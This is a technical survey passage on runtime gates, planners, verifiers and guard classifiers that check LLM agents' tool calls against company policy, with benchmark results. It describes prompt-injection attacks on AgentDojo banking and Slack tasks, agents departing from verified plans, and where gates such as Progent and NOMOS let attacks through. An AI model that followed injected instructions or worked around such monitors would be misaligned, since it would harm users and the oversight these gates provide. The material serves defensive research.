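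The graph also overestimates influence, because it treats everything an agent has read as a possible influence on its next action. The rules still deny the email if the agent opened the confidential file for another purpose and the email contains only a summary of the supplier's document. A value-flow rule on the email's text would be more precise, but it is hard to apply to prose that a language model has written.

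Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE kept attack success about as low as information-flow control, an established defence that tracks labels on data, while the agent completed substantially more tasks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the earlier version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several frontier models, with no violations in the monitored runs. Since compliance was below 100% even without violations, it must measure something more, presumably including whether the agent finished the task.

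### When blocking leaves the agent stuck

A gate can make a situation worse by blocking one call partway through a procedure. Suppose a customer wants to switch flights. The agent cancels the old booking, which the policy permits, and then tries to pay for the new one with two travel certificates when the policy allows only one. The gate correctly blocks the payment, leaving the customer without a flight.

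Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of blocking. In the mild version, the agent receives a warning, and the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. This raised the compliance score, the weighted share of constraints satisfied, for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.60 to 0.87, while two models with high initial scores fell slightly. Under the stricter version, which ends the run after three violations of the same constraint, three models scored lower than with no gate (Kimi-K2.6 fell from 0.83 to 0.72), because an aborted run leaves required steps undone. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a real transaction halfway could leave a system in an inconsistent state.

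### Soteria: verifying the plan first

Soteria tries to avoid such dead ends by having the agent write a plan, which a verifier checks before any tool runs. The plan is a guarded transition system, a flowchart with precise rules. Its states are stages of the procedure. Each transition between states makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must hold before the transition can occur.

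The main example in *Soteria* happens to use the same two cancellation rules as the invented airline. This is a first attempt at a plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetch the booking | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the booking | DONE |

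The plan looks sensible but never checks whether the customer has flown.

To find such errors for all bookings at once, the verifier computes a symbolic state for each stage. This is a formula, Σ(s), that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have on reaching state s. If a transition with guard g calls a tool whose contract guarantees the postcondition Q, the next state inherits

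Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q.

If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". At DO_CANCEL, the symbolic state contains the results of the lookup and the time calculation, together with hours ≤ 24, but nothing about flown flights.

The verifier then generates verification conditions, which are formulas that must be valid for the plan to be correct. It passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3. The conditions cover three properties.

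The first is the entailment test on each tool's contract: Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the precondition, for example that a payment is positive.

The second is progress. Each non-terminal state must be reachable, so Σ(s) must be satisfiable. At least one way out must also be open, which means

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

If the guards in CHECK_RULES were "hours < 24" and "hours > 24", this condition would fail, because neither guard would cover a booking exactly 24 hours old.

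The third is compliance with the policy. The verifier keeps extra records that exist only in the proof: a step counter, a log of calls to each relevant tool, and a map of the tools whose results contributed to each variable. It expresses "earlier" as a comparison of step numbers. The flown-status rule becomes an assertion that every entry in the cancellation log has a matching entry in the log of flown-status checks, with a lower step number and the result "true". The assertion must hold at every end state of the plan. In the flawed plan, the path through DO_CANCEL cancels without a check, so Dafny reports an error and the planner tries again. The plan needs both the check and a guard that uses its result to allow cancellation only when no flight has been flown.

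Value flow uses the map of contributing tools. If the plan computes `amount = price / 2` and `price` came from the booking lookup, then `amount` also gets the lookup's label. However, all calls to the same tool share one label. If the agent looks up two bookings, a plan that refunds the second using the price of the first could satisfy the value-flow formula above. The 24 airline rules in Soteria's evaluation compare arguments with earlier inputs and outputs, and none uses value flow.

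Long plans are hard for a language model to write correctly. Soteria therefore has a library of already verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellation. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool and rely on its contract. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks and up to eight retries, 65 of 68 planning rounds with sub-plans (95.6%) ended in a fully verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 (63.3%) without them. About half of the plans with sub-plans passed on the first attempt. If no plan passes in full, Soteria continues with the one that satisfies the most conditions and warns the agent about the remaining conditions.

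### The monitor and the way forward

The agent that carries out the plan is still a language model and may depart from it, so Soteria also has a runtime monitor. The monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and checks the resulting trace against the rules with ordinary code instead of a solver. If the agent tries to cancel without checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing.

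The agent also receives the plan as a shrinking list of remaining steps. Once it learns that a booking is 26 hours old, for example, the cancellation branch disappears from the list. If a call is blocked, the agent can go back to this list instead of improvising. By default, it may make calls outside the plan as long as they break no rule. A strict mode permits only the steps in the plan, but it would also block a harmless lookup of another booking that the customer mentioned in passing.

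The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, which tests long procedures with files, documents and the command line. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Soteria's conformance was 100% with every model on every set of tasks, while no alternative exceeded 93%. Its task success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

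The smallest gain in this range, for Haiku on Toolathlon, is two tasks out of 43. The largest is for Opus 4.6 on retail, where success rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information and then handed the customer to a human employee. The plan specified which change to make and when, so most of this gain came from guidance, not from blocking violations. The baseline also seems weak, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 76.5% without any gate in Kamath and colleagues' tests on the older version of the retail tasks. All models in the Soteria tests ran at low reasoning effort where that setting existed, and Opus might have needed the plan less with more effort.

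Most of the results come from a single attempt per task. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria then averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, two models completed fewer tasks with Soteria when tasks completed with violations are counted. Opus fell from 13 tasks to 8, although only 5 of the 13 were free of violations. Many Toolathlon rules require precautions, such as reading a file back after writing it, so breaking one may have done no harm.

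These tests measure conformance to Soteria's own specifications, some of which the researchers corrected or added while auditing the results. The airline and retail lists both omit the requirement that the customer confirm a change, because the rules cover only tool calls. The airline policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the published formula accepts either amount in both cases. An agent could therefore pay the higher rate for a delay and still score 100%.

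### What foresight adds, and what breaks it

A gate that checks one call at a time can enforce rules about the past, because everything it has to check is already in the trace. Rules about the future are harder to enforce this way. For example, "read the file back after writing it" isn't broken when the agent writes the file, and by the end of the session it is too late to block anything. Plan verification can require the follow-up step on every path that finishes the task. Agent-C falls between these two approaches. Its search for a compliant continuation can rule out a call that makes compliance impossible, but it doesn't give the agent steps to follow.

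A plan could also prevent the failed flight switch by checking the payment before it cancels the old booking. But the verifier doesn't require this order by default. A plan may end in a halting state, meaning that it cannot continue safely, so a plan that cancels first and halts when the payment is invalid could pass every check. To rule out such a plan, someone has to write a rule that the agent may not cancel the old booking until it has a valid payment for the new one.

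The proof also assumes that tools behave as their contracts specify. If a cancellation tool returns without having cancelled the booking, Soteria aborts the run, since its conclusions about later steps may no longer hold. The abort can't undo the effects of the call, which has already run. The customer may also change their mind or mention a second booking, so Soteria makes a new plan in every round of dialogue and can plan only as far as the current request. Plans can't contain loops, so one plan can't express "keep offering flights until the customer accepts one".

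The agent's departures from its plan are the largest source of violations. The researchers measured this by adding Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor. Gemini 3 Flash committed 27 and 22. Adding the monitor reduced both models' violations to zero and raised task success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini. The researchers did not test the monitor without a plan, so the experiment can't separate the plan's contribution from that of the monitor, which blocks bad calls and explains why.

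## Verifying the policy in advance and running it without a solver

If the gate has all the relevant facts about a proposed call, ordinary code can evaluate the rules without a solver. Questions about the policy itself are harder because they concern every call an agent could make. For example, the airline might want to know whether a rule ever has an effect, or whether any combination of facts would let the agent cancel a flown booking. The answers change only when the policy does, so an organisation can run a solver or a proof assistant once for each version of its policy and then evaluate the finished rules for each call.

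### Cedar rules in AgentCore

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules that AWS developed. AWS uses it in Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, where a feature called Policy checks each tool call as it passes through a gateway. AWS previewed Policy in December 2025 and announced its full release on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

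A Cedar rule either permits or forbids an action. It names who is asking (the principal), the action and the resource, and can add conditions. A rule for the invented airline could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CancelReservation",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.bookedAt.offset(duration("24h"))
      >= context.system.now &&
  context.input.flightsFlown == 0
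};
```

`offset` adds 24 hours to the booking time. The customer who booked at 9:00 on Monday had until 9:00 on Tuesday to cancel but asks at 16:00 that day, so the condition is false and the rule doesn't apply. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the gateway blocks the call.

Default deny avoids the problem that Winston and colleagues had with if-then rules in their SMT encoding. "You may cancel within 24 hours" can be written directly as a `permit` rule, because Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. Exceptions are also simpler. The airline could permit cancellations within 24 hours and add a separate `forbid` rule for flown bookings. In SMT-LIB, these two clauses contradicted each other for a recent booking with a flown flight. In Cedar, a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule, whatever their order, so the gateway blocks the cancellation.

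The example also has a weakness, because the agent would supply the booking time and the number of flown flights that the rule checks. `context.input` contains the arguments of the tool call, so the airline would have to add both values to the cancellation tool's arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes such inputs, which come from the language model, from facts about the user in a login token, which the model can't alter. If the agent gives a false booking time, Cedar will evaluate the rule correctly, but on the false value.

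Missing values have the same uneven effect as in NOMOS. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. If a separate `forbid` rule for flown flights fails because the value is missing, the 24-hour rule can let the cancellation through. Checking first that the value exists avoids the error, but the `forbid` rule still doesn't apply. Making the flown-flights check a condition of the `permit` rule, as in the example, is therefore safer.

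### How the analyser uses a solver

Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which makes evaluation fast and the language easier to analyse. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that the designers balanced its features so that rules have a sound and complete translation into logic. A formula then has a solution exactly when a matching request exists, so the analyser raises no false alarms and misses no cases. The formulas are also decidable, so a solver can always settle them in principle.

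The analyser leaves the request x unspecified and asks the solver whether any request has a certain property. Let allowed(x) mean that at least one `permit` rule applies to x and no `forbid` rule does. The main checks then amount to these queries:

| Question | Formula | Result that reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does this rule ever apply? | condition(x) | UNSAT: it never does |
| Does this `permit` rule allow every use of the tool? | ¬condition(x) | UNSAT: it does |
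| Does a `forbid` rule cancel out a `permit` rule? | permit(x) ∧ ¬forbid(x) | UNSAT: the `permit` rule has no effect |
| Does the new policy allow more than the old one? | allowed_new(x) ∧ ¬allowed_old(x) | SAT: it does, and the solution is an example |

AWS gives an example of each. A refund rule that requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum never applies, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". A discount rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items allows the discount on every order. A rule that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers has no effect if another rule forbids them any refund below $500.

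In the fourth and least obvious example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion covers only orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the policy, even though an extra condition looks like a tighter rule, because a customer can now get the discount on 73 limited-edition items. The analyser reports that the new version is more permissive.

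AgentCore analyses the whole set of rules when a developer attaches it to a gateway, and rejects the set if it finds an error. It also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny.

These checks find rules that are suspicious regardless of what the policy was meant to say. They would not catch the earlier mistake of allowing a cancellation if the booking is recent *or* unflown, because that rule applies to some requests but not others and conflicts with no other rule. To find the error, the analyser would need to compare the rule with a correct version. It could then return the 31-hour-old booking with no flown flights as a counterexample.

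### Generating Cedar rules

Developers can also write their rules in English. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then generates candidate Cedar rules, checks them against the tools' descriptions, and uses automated reasoning to look for conditions that are impossible, too permissive or too restrictive.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a similar loop in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. A language model writes Cedar rules from the agent's system prompt, tool definitions and policy documents, and two critics check them. The hard critic is deterministic. According to Yu and colleagues, it runs Cedar's analyser, which detects vacuous and conflicting rules. The soft critic is a language model that judges whether the rules reflect the meaning of the original text. The first model revises the rules using feedback from both critics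 until the rules reach a quality threshold.

The soft critic is needed because the analyser can't read the policy text. But if both models misread a clause in the same way, the faulty rules will still pass. *AutoCedar* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by fixing a formal target before the model writes any rules. The system derives the target from reviewed documents and links each part to its source sentence. If a candidate rule misses the target, the model receives a counterexample and must revise the rule without changing the target.

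*AutoCedar*'s rules were equivalent to the correct ones in 89.0% of 200 cases with known correct policies, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote Cedar directly. A second test used requests from written requirements in healthcare, education and conference management. *AutoCedar* could express 85.4% of the requests and decided 99.3% of those correctly. That is about 85% of all requests, compared with about 35% for direct generation. When the researchers supplied the target, *AutoCedar* met it on all 221 tasks of their benchmark, so most of the remaining errors probably come from deriving the target from the text.

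### Contracts for Python guards

VeriGuard, the system by Miculicich and colleagues, applies the same idea to ordinary Python. The language model that writes the policy function also writes a formal contract for it. According to Yu and colleagues, the contracts are Hoare triples, written {P} C {Q}. A triple states that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. For the airline's cancellation check, it could be:

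{hours ≥ 0 ∧ flown ≥ 0} allowed = may_cancel(hours, flown) {allowed ⇒ hours ≤ 24 ∧ flown = 0}

A verifier called Nagini tries to prove the triple for all inputs. If the function contains the mistaken "or", the proof fails and produces a counterexample, which the model uses to rewrite the function. Once the proof succeeds, the function runs as normal code. If the function rejects an action, VeriGuard can block the action, end the task or work out a new plan with the agent.

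This contract rules out misses but not false blocks. A function that always refuses would satisfy it, because the contract constrains only the cases in which `allowed` is true. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ would also require the function to allow every compliant cancellation. A more serious problem is that the contract and the function come from the same request, so the model may put the same misreading in both, as with ToolGuard's generated tests. Nagini will then prove that the function satisfies the contract, even though both are wrong.

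### Adding history to Cedar

Cedar alone can't enforce "refund each booking at most once", because it evaluates only the current request. AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier calls. In the example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. The airline could similarly require that an earlier lookup of the same booking showed no flown flights. The rule would then take this fact from a tool result, not from the agent's arguments.

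However, Cedar's analyser doesn't support these temporal conditions, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), so a policy that uses them can't be formally analysed in the same way. Yet rules about history are easy to get wrong. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the gate checks them. Changing a single word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, which blocks the third.

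The history also covers only one session, and the program making the request supplies the session's identifier. A customer who received a refund yesterday could therefore get another in a new conversation today. To enforce "at most once" across conversations, the airline would still need to record refunds in its database.

### LeanGuard's rules

LeanGuard, the gate by Sankar and colleagues, also has rules about history, but it comes with a proof that it evaluates them correctly. Lean is both a proof checker and a programming language, so the proofs are about the same code that decides each call.

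A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. Let c be the proposed call together with the facts about it and the history. If p₁ to pₖ are the permits that apply to c, r₁ to rₘ the requirements and f₁ to fₙ the forbids, then

allow(c) ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) ∧ no evaluation error.

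For the airline, one permit could cover the cancellation tool, with separate requirements for the 24-hour limit, the flown flights and the customer's confirmation. If 31 hours have passed, the first requirement is false, so the whole formula is false, however broad the permit is. LeanGuard differs from Cedar mainly in the last condition, fail-closed evaluation, because Cedar ignores a rule it can't evaluate.

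Three operators refer to the past:

- PREVIOUS means that something was true at the preceding relevant event.
- ONCE means that a matching event happened at some earlier point.
- SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event.

A policy can limit each operator to a time window and to events with the same customer, conversation or resource. "ONCE the agent checked the flown status", restricted to the current booking, expresses the airline's rule that the agent must check before cancelling. Without the restriction, checking any other booking would satisfy the condition. The operators only look backwards, so they can't require an agent to send a receipt after a refund.

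### What the soundness theorem covers

Sankar and colleagues define what a policy means in two independent ways. One is the evaluator, the program that goes through the history and returns true or false. The other is a mathematical definition in LeanLTL, a library for temporal logic, which deals with statements about sequences of events. Standard temporal logic is usually about later events, so Sankar and colleagues order the history from newest to oldest. ONCE then becomes the standard operator "eventually".

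LeanGuard comes with a proof that its evaluator returns true for exactly those histories that satisfy the mathematical definition. The proof is then extended to the complete formula, including the condition on errors. The resulting soundness theorem states that whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy's LeanLTL meaning. Lean checks the proofs when the policy is built, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything when a call arrives.

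The theorem rules out evaluator errors, such as measuring a time window from the wrong event, but it doesn't show that the rules are correct. If the Lean policy contained "recent or unflown", LeanGuard would provably enforce that mistake. For τ²-bench, an authoring tool based on a language model drafted the rules, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The final policy has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

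### LeanGuard on τ²-bench and DTap

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task once without a gate, once with a gate that reported only that a call had not run, and once with a gate that also named the violated rule and gave a hint.

Without a gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. With LeanGuard they executed none, as the design guarantees. The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, which seems very few compared with the 234 violating airline calls that Yu and colleagues counted in 250 runs. Much of the difference probably comes from confirmations, which were the most common problem in NOMOS's tests. The LeanGuard researchers could not check confirmations when they replayed the ungated runs, so the true number is likely to be higher than 33.

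The gate's effect on task success depended on the domain:

| Task success | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| **All** | **72.7%** | **68.9%** | **70.9%** |

The overall drop is statistically significant without feedback (p = 0.007) but not with it (p = 0.21). Retail accounts for nearly all of the drop. One possible reason is a retail rule limiting how often an agent may modify an order, which Sankar and colleagues made stricter than the benchmark's policy. This rule appeared in 158 of the 1,702 refusals across all domains. An airline or shop that adopted such a gate might therefore recover some of the lost tasks by correcting a single rule.

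On DTap, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The test deployment gave the agents read-only permissions, so they could not complete even harmless bookings or trades. In travel, finance and legal work, harmless tasks and direct attacks both had a success rate of zero, so those results don't show how well the gate tells them apart. The telecom results are more informative because harmless telecom tasks rarely need write calls. The success rate of direct attacks in telecom fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. No published result shows how LeanGuard would perform on DTap with permissions that allowed legitimate changes.

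### Recovering from a refusal

An agent that receives only a refusal often repeats the same call. In the τ²-bench tests, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also increased the cases in which the agent met the missing requirement and then completed the action, from 34 to 48. These recoveries are still a small share of the refused actions (9.1% with feedback and 5.5% without), partly because many refused actions should never happen.

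Sankar and colleagues also had Lean look for a correction itself. Given a refused call with arguments x, it searches a finite set C of edited arguments for a solution to

∃x′ ∈ C: acceptable_edit(x, x′) ∧ allow(c with x′ in place of x).

Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units, 60 of which are already spent, and the agent tries to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. Someone has to define which changes to the call are acceptable, because a permitted call is useless if it isn't what the customer wants.

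The researchers applied the search to 1,613 refusals after the runs had ended. Only 252 were due to the values of the arguments. The other refused calls needed, for instance, an earlier step or the customer's approval. Lean found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these edits, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method, and 18 changed the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

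The agents never saw these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown. Some indirect evidence suggests they would help. In 22 cases an agent later made the corrected call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. But agents that find the right correction on their own may be better at the task anyway.

### NOMOS as a gate

The NOMOS gate uses ordinary code to evaluate its compiled rules, ten for airline and five for retail, and is not backed by a theorem. Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate hand-written rules, so the gate was not scored by its own rules.

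| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violating | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Not violating | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Task success (pass^1) | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Task success without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

On the airline tasks, the number of write calls fell by two thirds, but the number of compliant calls hardly changed (119 and 113). This suggests that the gate did not lower the violation rate simply by preventing the agent from acting, but that conclusion depends on how one interprets the confirmation clause. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, only 36.8% of the ungated calls were violations, so about 223 were compliant and the gate halved that number.

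Task success on the airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which suggests that the agent didn't need most of the missing calls. This increase alone is not statistically significant, but the increase in pass^4, from 21.2% to 34.4%, is. However, the right outcome in some airline tasks is to change nothing, so an agent that does less can score higher. With Llama-3.3-70B and the same rules, write calls fell from 413 to 28 over 250 runs and compliant write calls fell from 54 to 26, yet task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. Preventing forbidden changes raises the score, but the benchmark may have too few tasks that require a change to show the harm done by an overly passive agent.

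Retail is a better test of whether a gate can reduce violations while the agent remains active. The agent made almost as many write calls as before, violations fell by nearly four fifths, and task success barely changed. More than half of the 40 remaining violations broke one of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One clause covers where refunds may go, and the other covers exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, mostly because its rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address.

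### Rules from the task or from the policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks each call against fixed conditions on tools and arguments, but it gets its rules from the user's task. If the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, a language model might write rules that let the agent read them but not send money. The model can revise the rules as the agent learns more. An SMT solver determines whether a revision narrows or expands the agent's permissions, much as Cedar's analyser compares two versions of a policy. This prevents expansions from going unnoticed.

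Yu and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same 26-billion-parameter model for the agent and for writing Progent's rules:

| | Attack success | Success on harmless tasks | Success on user tasks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". The user had not named an account, so rules based on the request could not restrict the payment to the right one. The NOMOS rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history.

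The comparison favours NOMOS in some respects. Its developers wrote the banking policy and revised it after seeing runs on harmless tasks. A stronger model might also have written better rules for Progent, which had 1.0% attack success and a drop of 3 percentage points on harmless tasks in its own evaluation. The 8.3-point difference between the two systems on harmless tasks is not significant, because the suite has only 16 user tasks. Attack success was 0.0%, but in 8 of the 288 attacked runs the injected text still led the agent to send money to someone already in the history.

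Progent is less suitable for enforcing company policy. When Sankar and colleagues ran it on τ²-bench, agents executed forbidden calls in 36 of 1,390 runs, compared with 28 without a gate, a difference that could be due to chance. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because Progent derives its rules from the customer's request, which doesn't contain the airline's policy. If a customer asks the agent to cancel a 31-hour-old booking, the derived rules would probably allow it.

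### The cost on Slack tasks

The strictness that protects the bank account also makes NOMOS nearly unusable on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Attack success there fell from 70.5% to 0.0%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Success on harmless tasks also fell by 5.0 points in the travel suite and 22.5 points in the office suite.

The Slack rules require the user to have named every channel or person the agent writes to and every web address it opens. But a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the link in Bob's message, just as it would find an attacker's link in a malicious one, so the rule can't distinguish between the two. Somewhat more than half of the loss comes from the compiler's repair of the Slack rule that never fired.

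An organisation could accept links from colleagues, for example, but it would then have to decide which colleagues to trust and what happens if an attacker takes over one of their accounts. A solver could only check that the rules implement these decisions, not make them.

### What a solver would add to NOMOS

Yu and colleagues claim that every kind of structural defect they observed in the airline and retail rules can be found without a solver, a prover or a language model. The claim is consistent with the checks described earlier, which only compare lists of tools, arguments and conditions.

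The claim holds partly because the rule language is restricted. Each NOMOS rule contains a single named condition, such as `cancellation_ineligible`, whose contents the compiler doesn't analyze. Rule writers can't combine conditions, so they can't write a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. Cedar does allow combined conditions, and finding contradictions among arbitrary comparisons of amounts, dates and categories calls for a solver.

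The conditions still contain the difficult logic. In τ²-bench, a customer may cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or their insurance covers the reason. The function behind `cancellation_ineligible` has to combine these grounds correctly, and NOMOS's static checks would not detect a missing one. Proving the function against a contract like VeriGuard's could establish that it is correct for every possible booking. The proof would need redoing only when the function or the grounds for cancellation changed, so this may be the most worthwhile use of a verifier in a system like NOMOS.

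NOMOS also misses deadlocks in which two rules each block the tool that the other depends on. A simple search could find these without a solver. It would start with the tools available at the beginning of a conversation, add the tools that their results unlock, and repeat until there are no more to add. Any tool still missing is permanently blocked. A solver would be useful if the conditions also involved amounts or dates.

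A solver could also check a rule against a separate statement of what the policy permits. The NOMOS rule for basic economy tickets wrongly blocked passengers from changing cabin while keeping their flights. Replaying old conversations didn't flag the rule, because the gate would have refused 31 of the 43 calls to that tool in successful runs (72%), below the 90% threshold. A solver would have found the error by searching for a permitted cabin change that the rule blocks. But someone would first have had to formalise the clause on cabin changes, which was also missing from the hand-written reference rules.

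## Guard classifiers and LLM verifiers

A learned check takes the whole policy text as input, including clauses that NOMOS had no rule for, such as the one that lets basic economy passengers change cabin. Only testing can show whether the model applies such a clause correctly.

### From text to verdict

In the late cancellation example, the input would contain the policy, the conversation with the result of the booking lookup, and the proposed `cancel_reservation` call. The output may be a label such as "violation", a list of broken rules, or a number. Some models also give a written reason.

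Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes such a judge as a score with a threshold. The gate blocks a call if

s(history, call) ≥ θ,

where a higher score s means that a violation seems more likely. A model that answers "violation" or "no violation" assigns a probability to each answer, so the gate can use the probability of "violation" as the score. Suppose a guard classifier produces these (invented) scores for four customers who have flown no flights:

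| Hours since booking | Does the policy permit cancellation? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | 0.08 |
| 23 | Yes | 0.52 |
| 25 | No | 0.46 |
| 31 | No | 0.93 |

With θ = 0.5, the gate correctly blocks the cancellation at 31 hours and allows the one at 7 hours, but it wrongly blocks the one at 23 hours and allows the one at 25 hours. Lowering θ to 0.4 blocks the 25-hour cancellation but still blocks the 23-hour one. Raising it to 0.6 allows the 23-hour cancellation but still allows the 25-hour one. No threshold gets all four right, because the model gave the 23-hour booking a higher score than the 25-hour one.

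The score can only reflect what the model receives. Ray took the final call from 123 AgentDojo task plans and made two versions of each case, differing only in whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the call can't distinguish the two versions. When the input included the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 96.7% of pairs (counting ties as half). A judge with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

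### PolicyGuardBench and PolicyGuard-4B

Guard classifiers learn from labelled examples. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a set of 59,997 such examples, and PolicyGuard-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on them. Both date from October 2025. Each example pairs one rule with the record of a web agent's session, and the model must decide whether the session violates the rule.

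The researchers made the examples in four steps:

1. They collected 733 sessions in which an agent operated imitation websites (a forum, a map, a code host, a shop and the shop's administration pages). They reduced each session to lines such as "Click button 'View Order'".
2. GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each session, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". After filtering, 2,195 rules remained.
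3. The researchers paired sessions with relevant rules, using text similarity, keywords and a language model's rating. This gave 314,556 pairs, from which they selected a more balanced subset. Of this subset, 42.4% are violations.
4. People labelled a sample to establish guidelines. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, then imitated their labelling, and people reviewed the cases where it was unsure or inconsistent.

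Training adjusted Qwen3-4B, a general model, to make the correct label more likely. No session appears in both the training and test sets. The table compares the trained model with general models prompted to do the same task. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a high score requires both to be high.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 69.0% | 53.5% | 26 ms |
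| **PolicyGuard-4B** | **90.1%** | **87.6%** | **23 ms** |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 87.7% | 51 ms |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.5% | 88.8% | 305 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 86.8% | 1,238 ms |

Training helped the small model a lot, but it only performed about as well as larger models that had no special training. Its main advantage is speed, though Gemma-3-12B is fairly close.

Imperfect labels may also explain why the scores are similar. People who re-labelled 287 examples agreed with the original labels in 89.8% of cases. If about one label in ten is wrong or debatable, a perfect judge would also score around 90%, and the benchmark could not show that the judge was better than the models in the table.

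The accuracy figure combines two very different error rates. Wen and colleagues counted 1,091 errors in 12,000 test examples, and 90.3% of them were missed violations. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, PolicyGuard-4B misses about 19% of violations and wrongly blocks about 1.5% of compliant examples. Its error rate was 10.0% on sessions longer than nine steps and 8.4% on shorter ones. Typical errors were overlooking a missing final confirmation and confusing a click on a text box with typing in it.

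A low false-block rate on single rules doesn't guarantee a usable gate, because the model checks one rule at a time and a policy may have many. With the model's 1.5% false-block rate and a policy of 40 rules, the chance that at least one rule wrongly blocks a compliant call is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%, if errors are independent. The actual rate may be lower, since errors are probably correlated and a gate could skip irrelevant rules.

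### New websites and unfinished sessions

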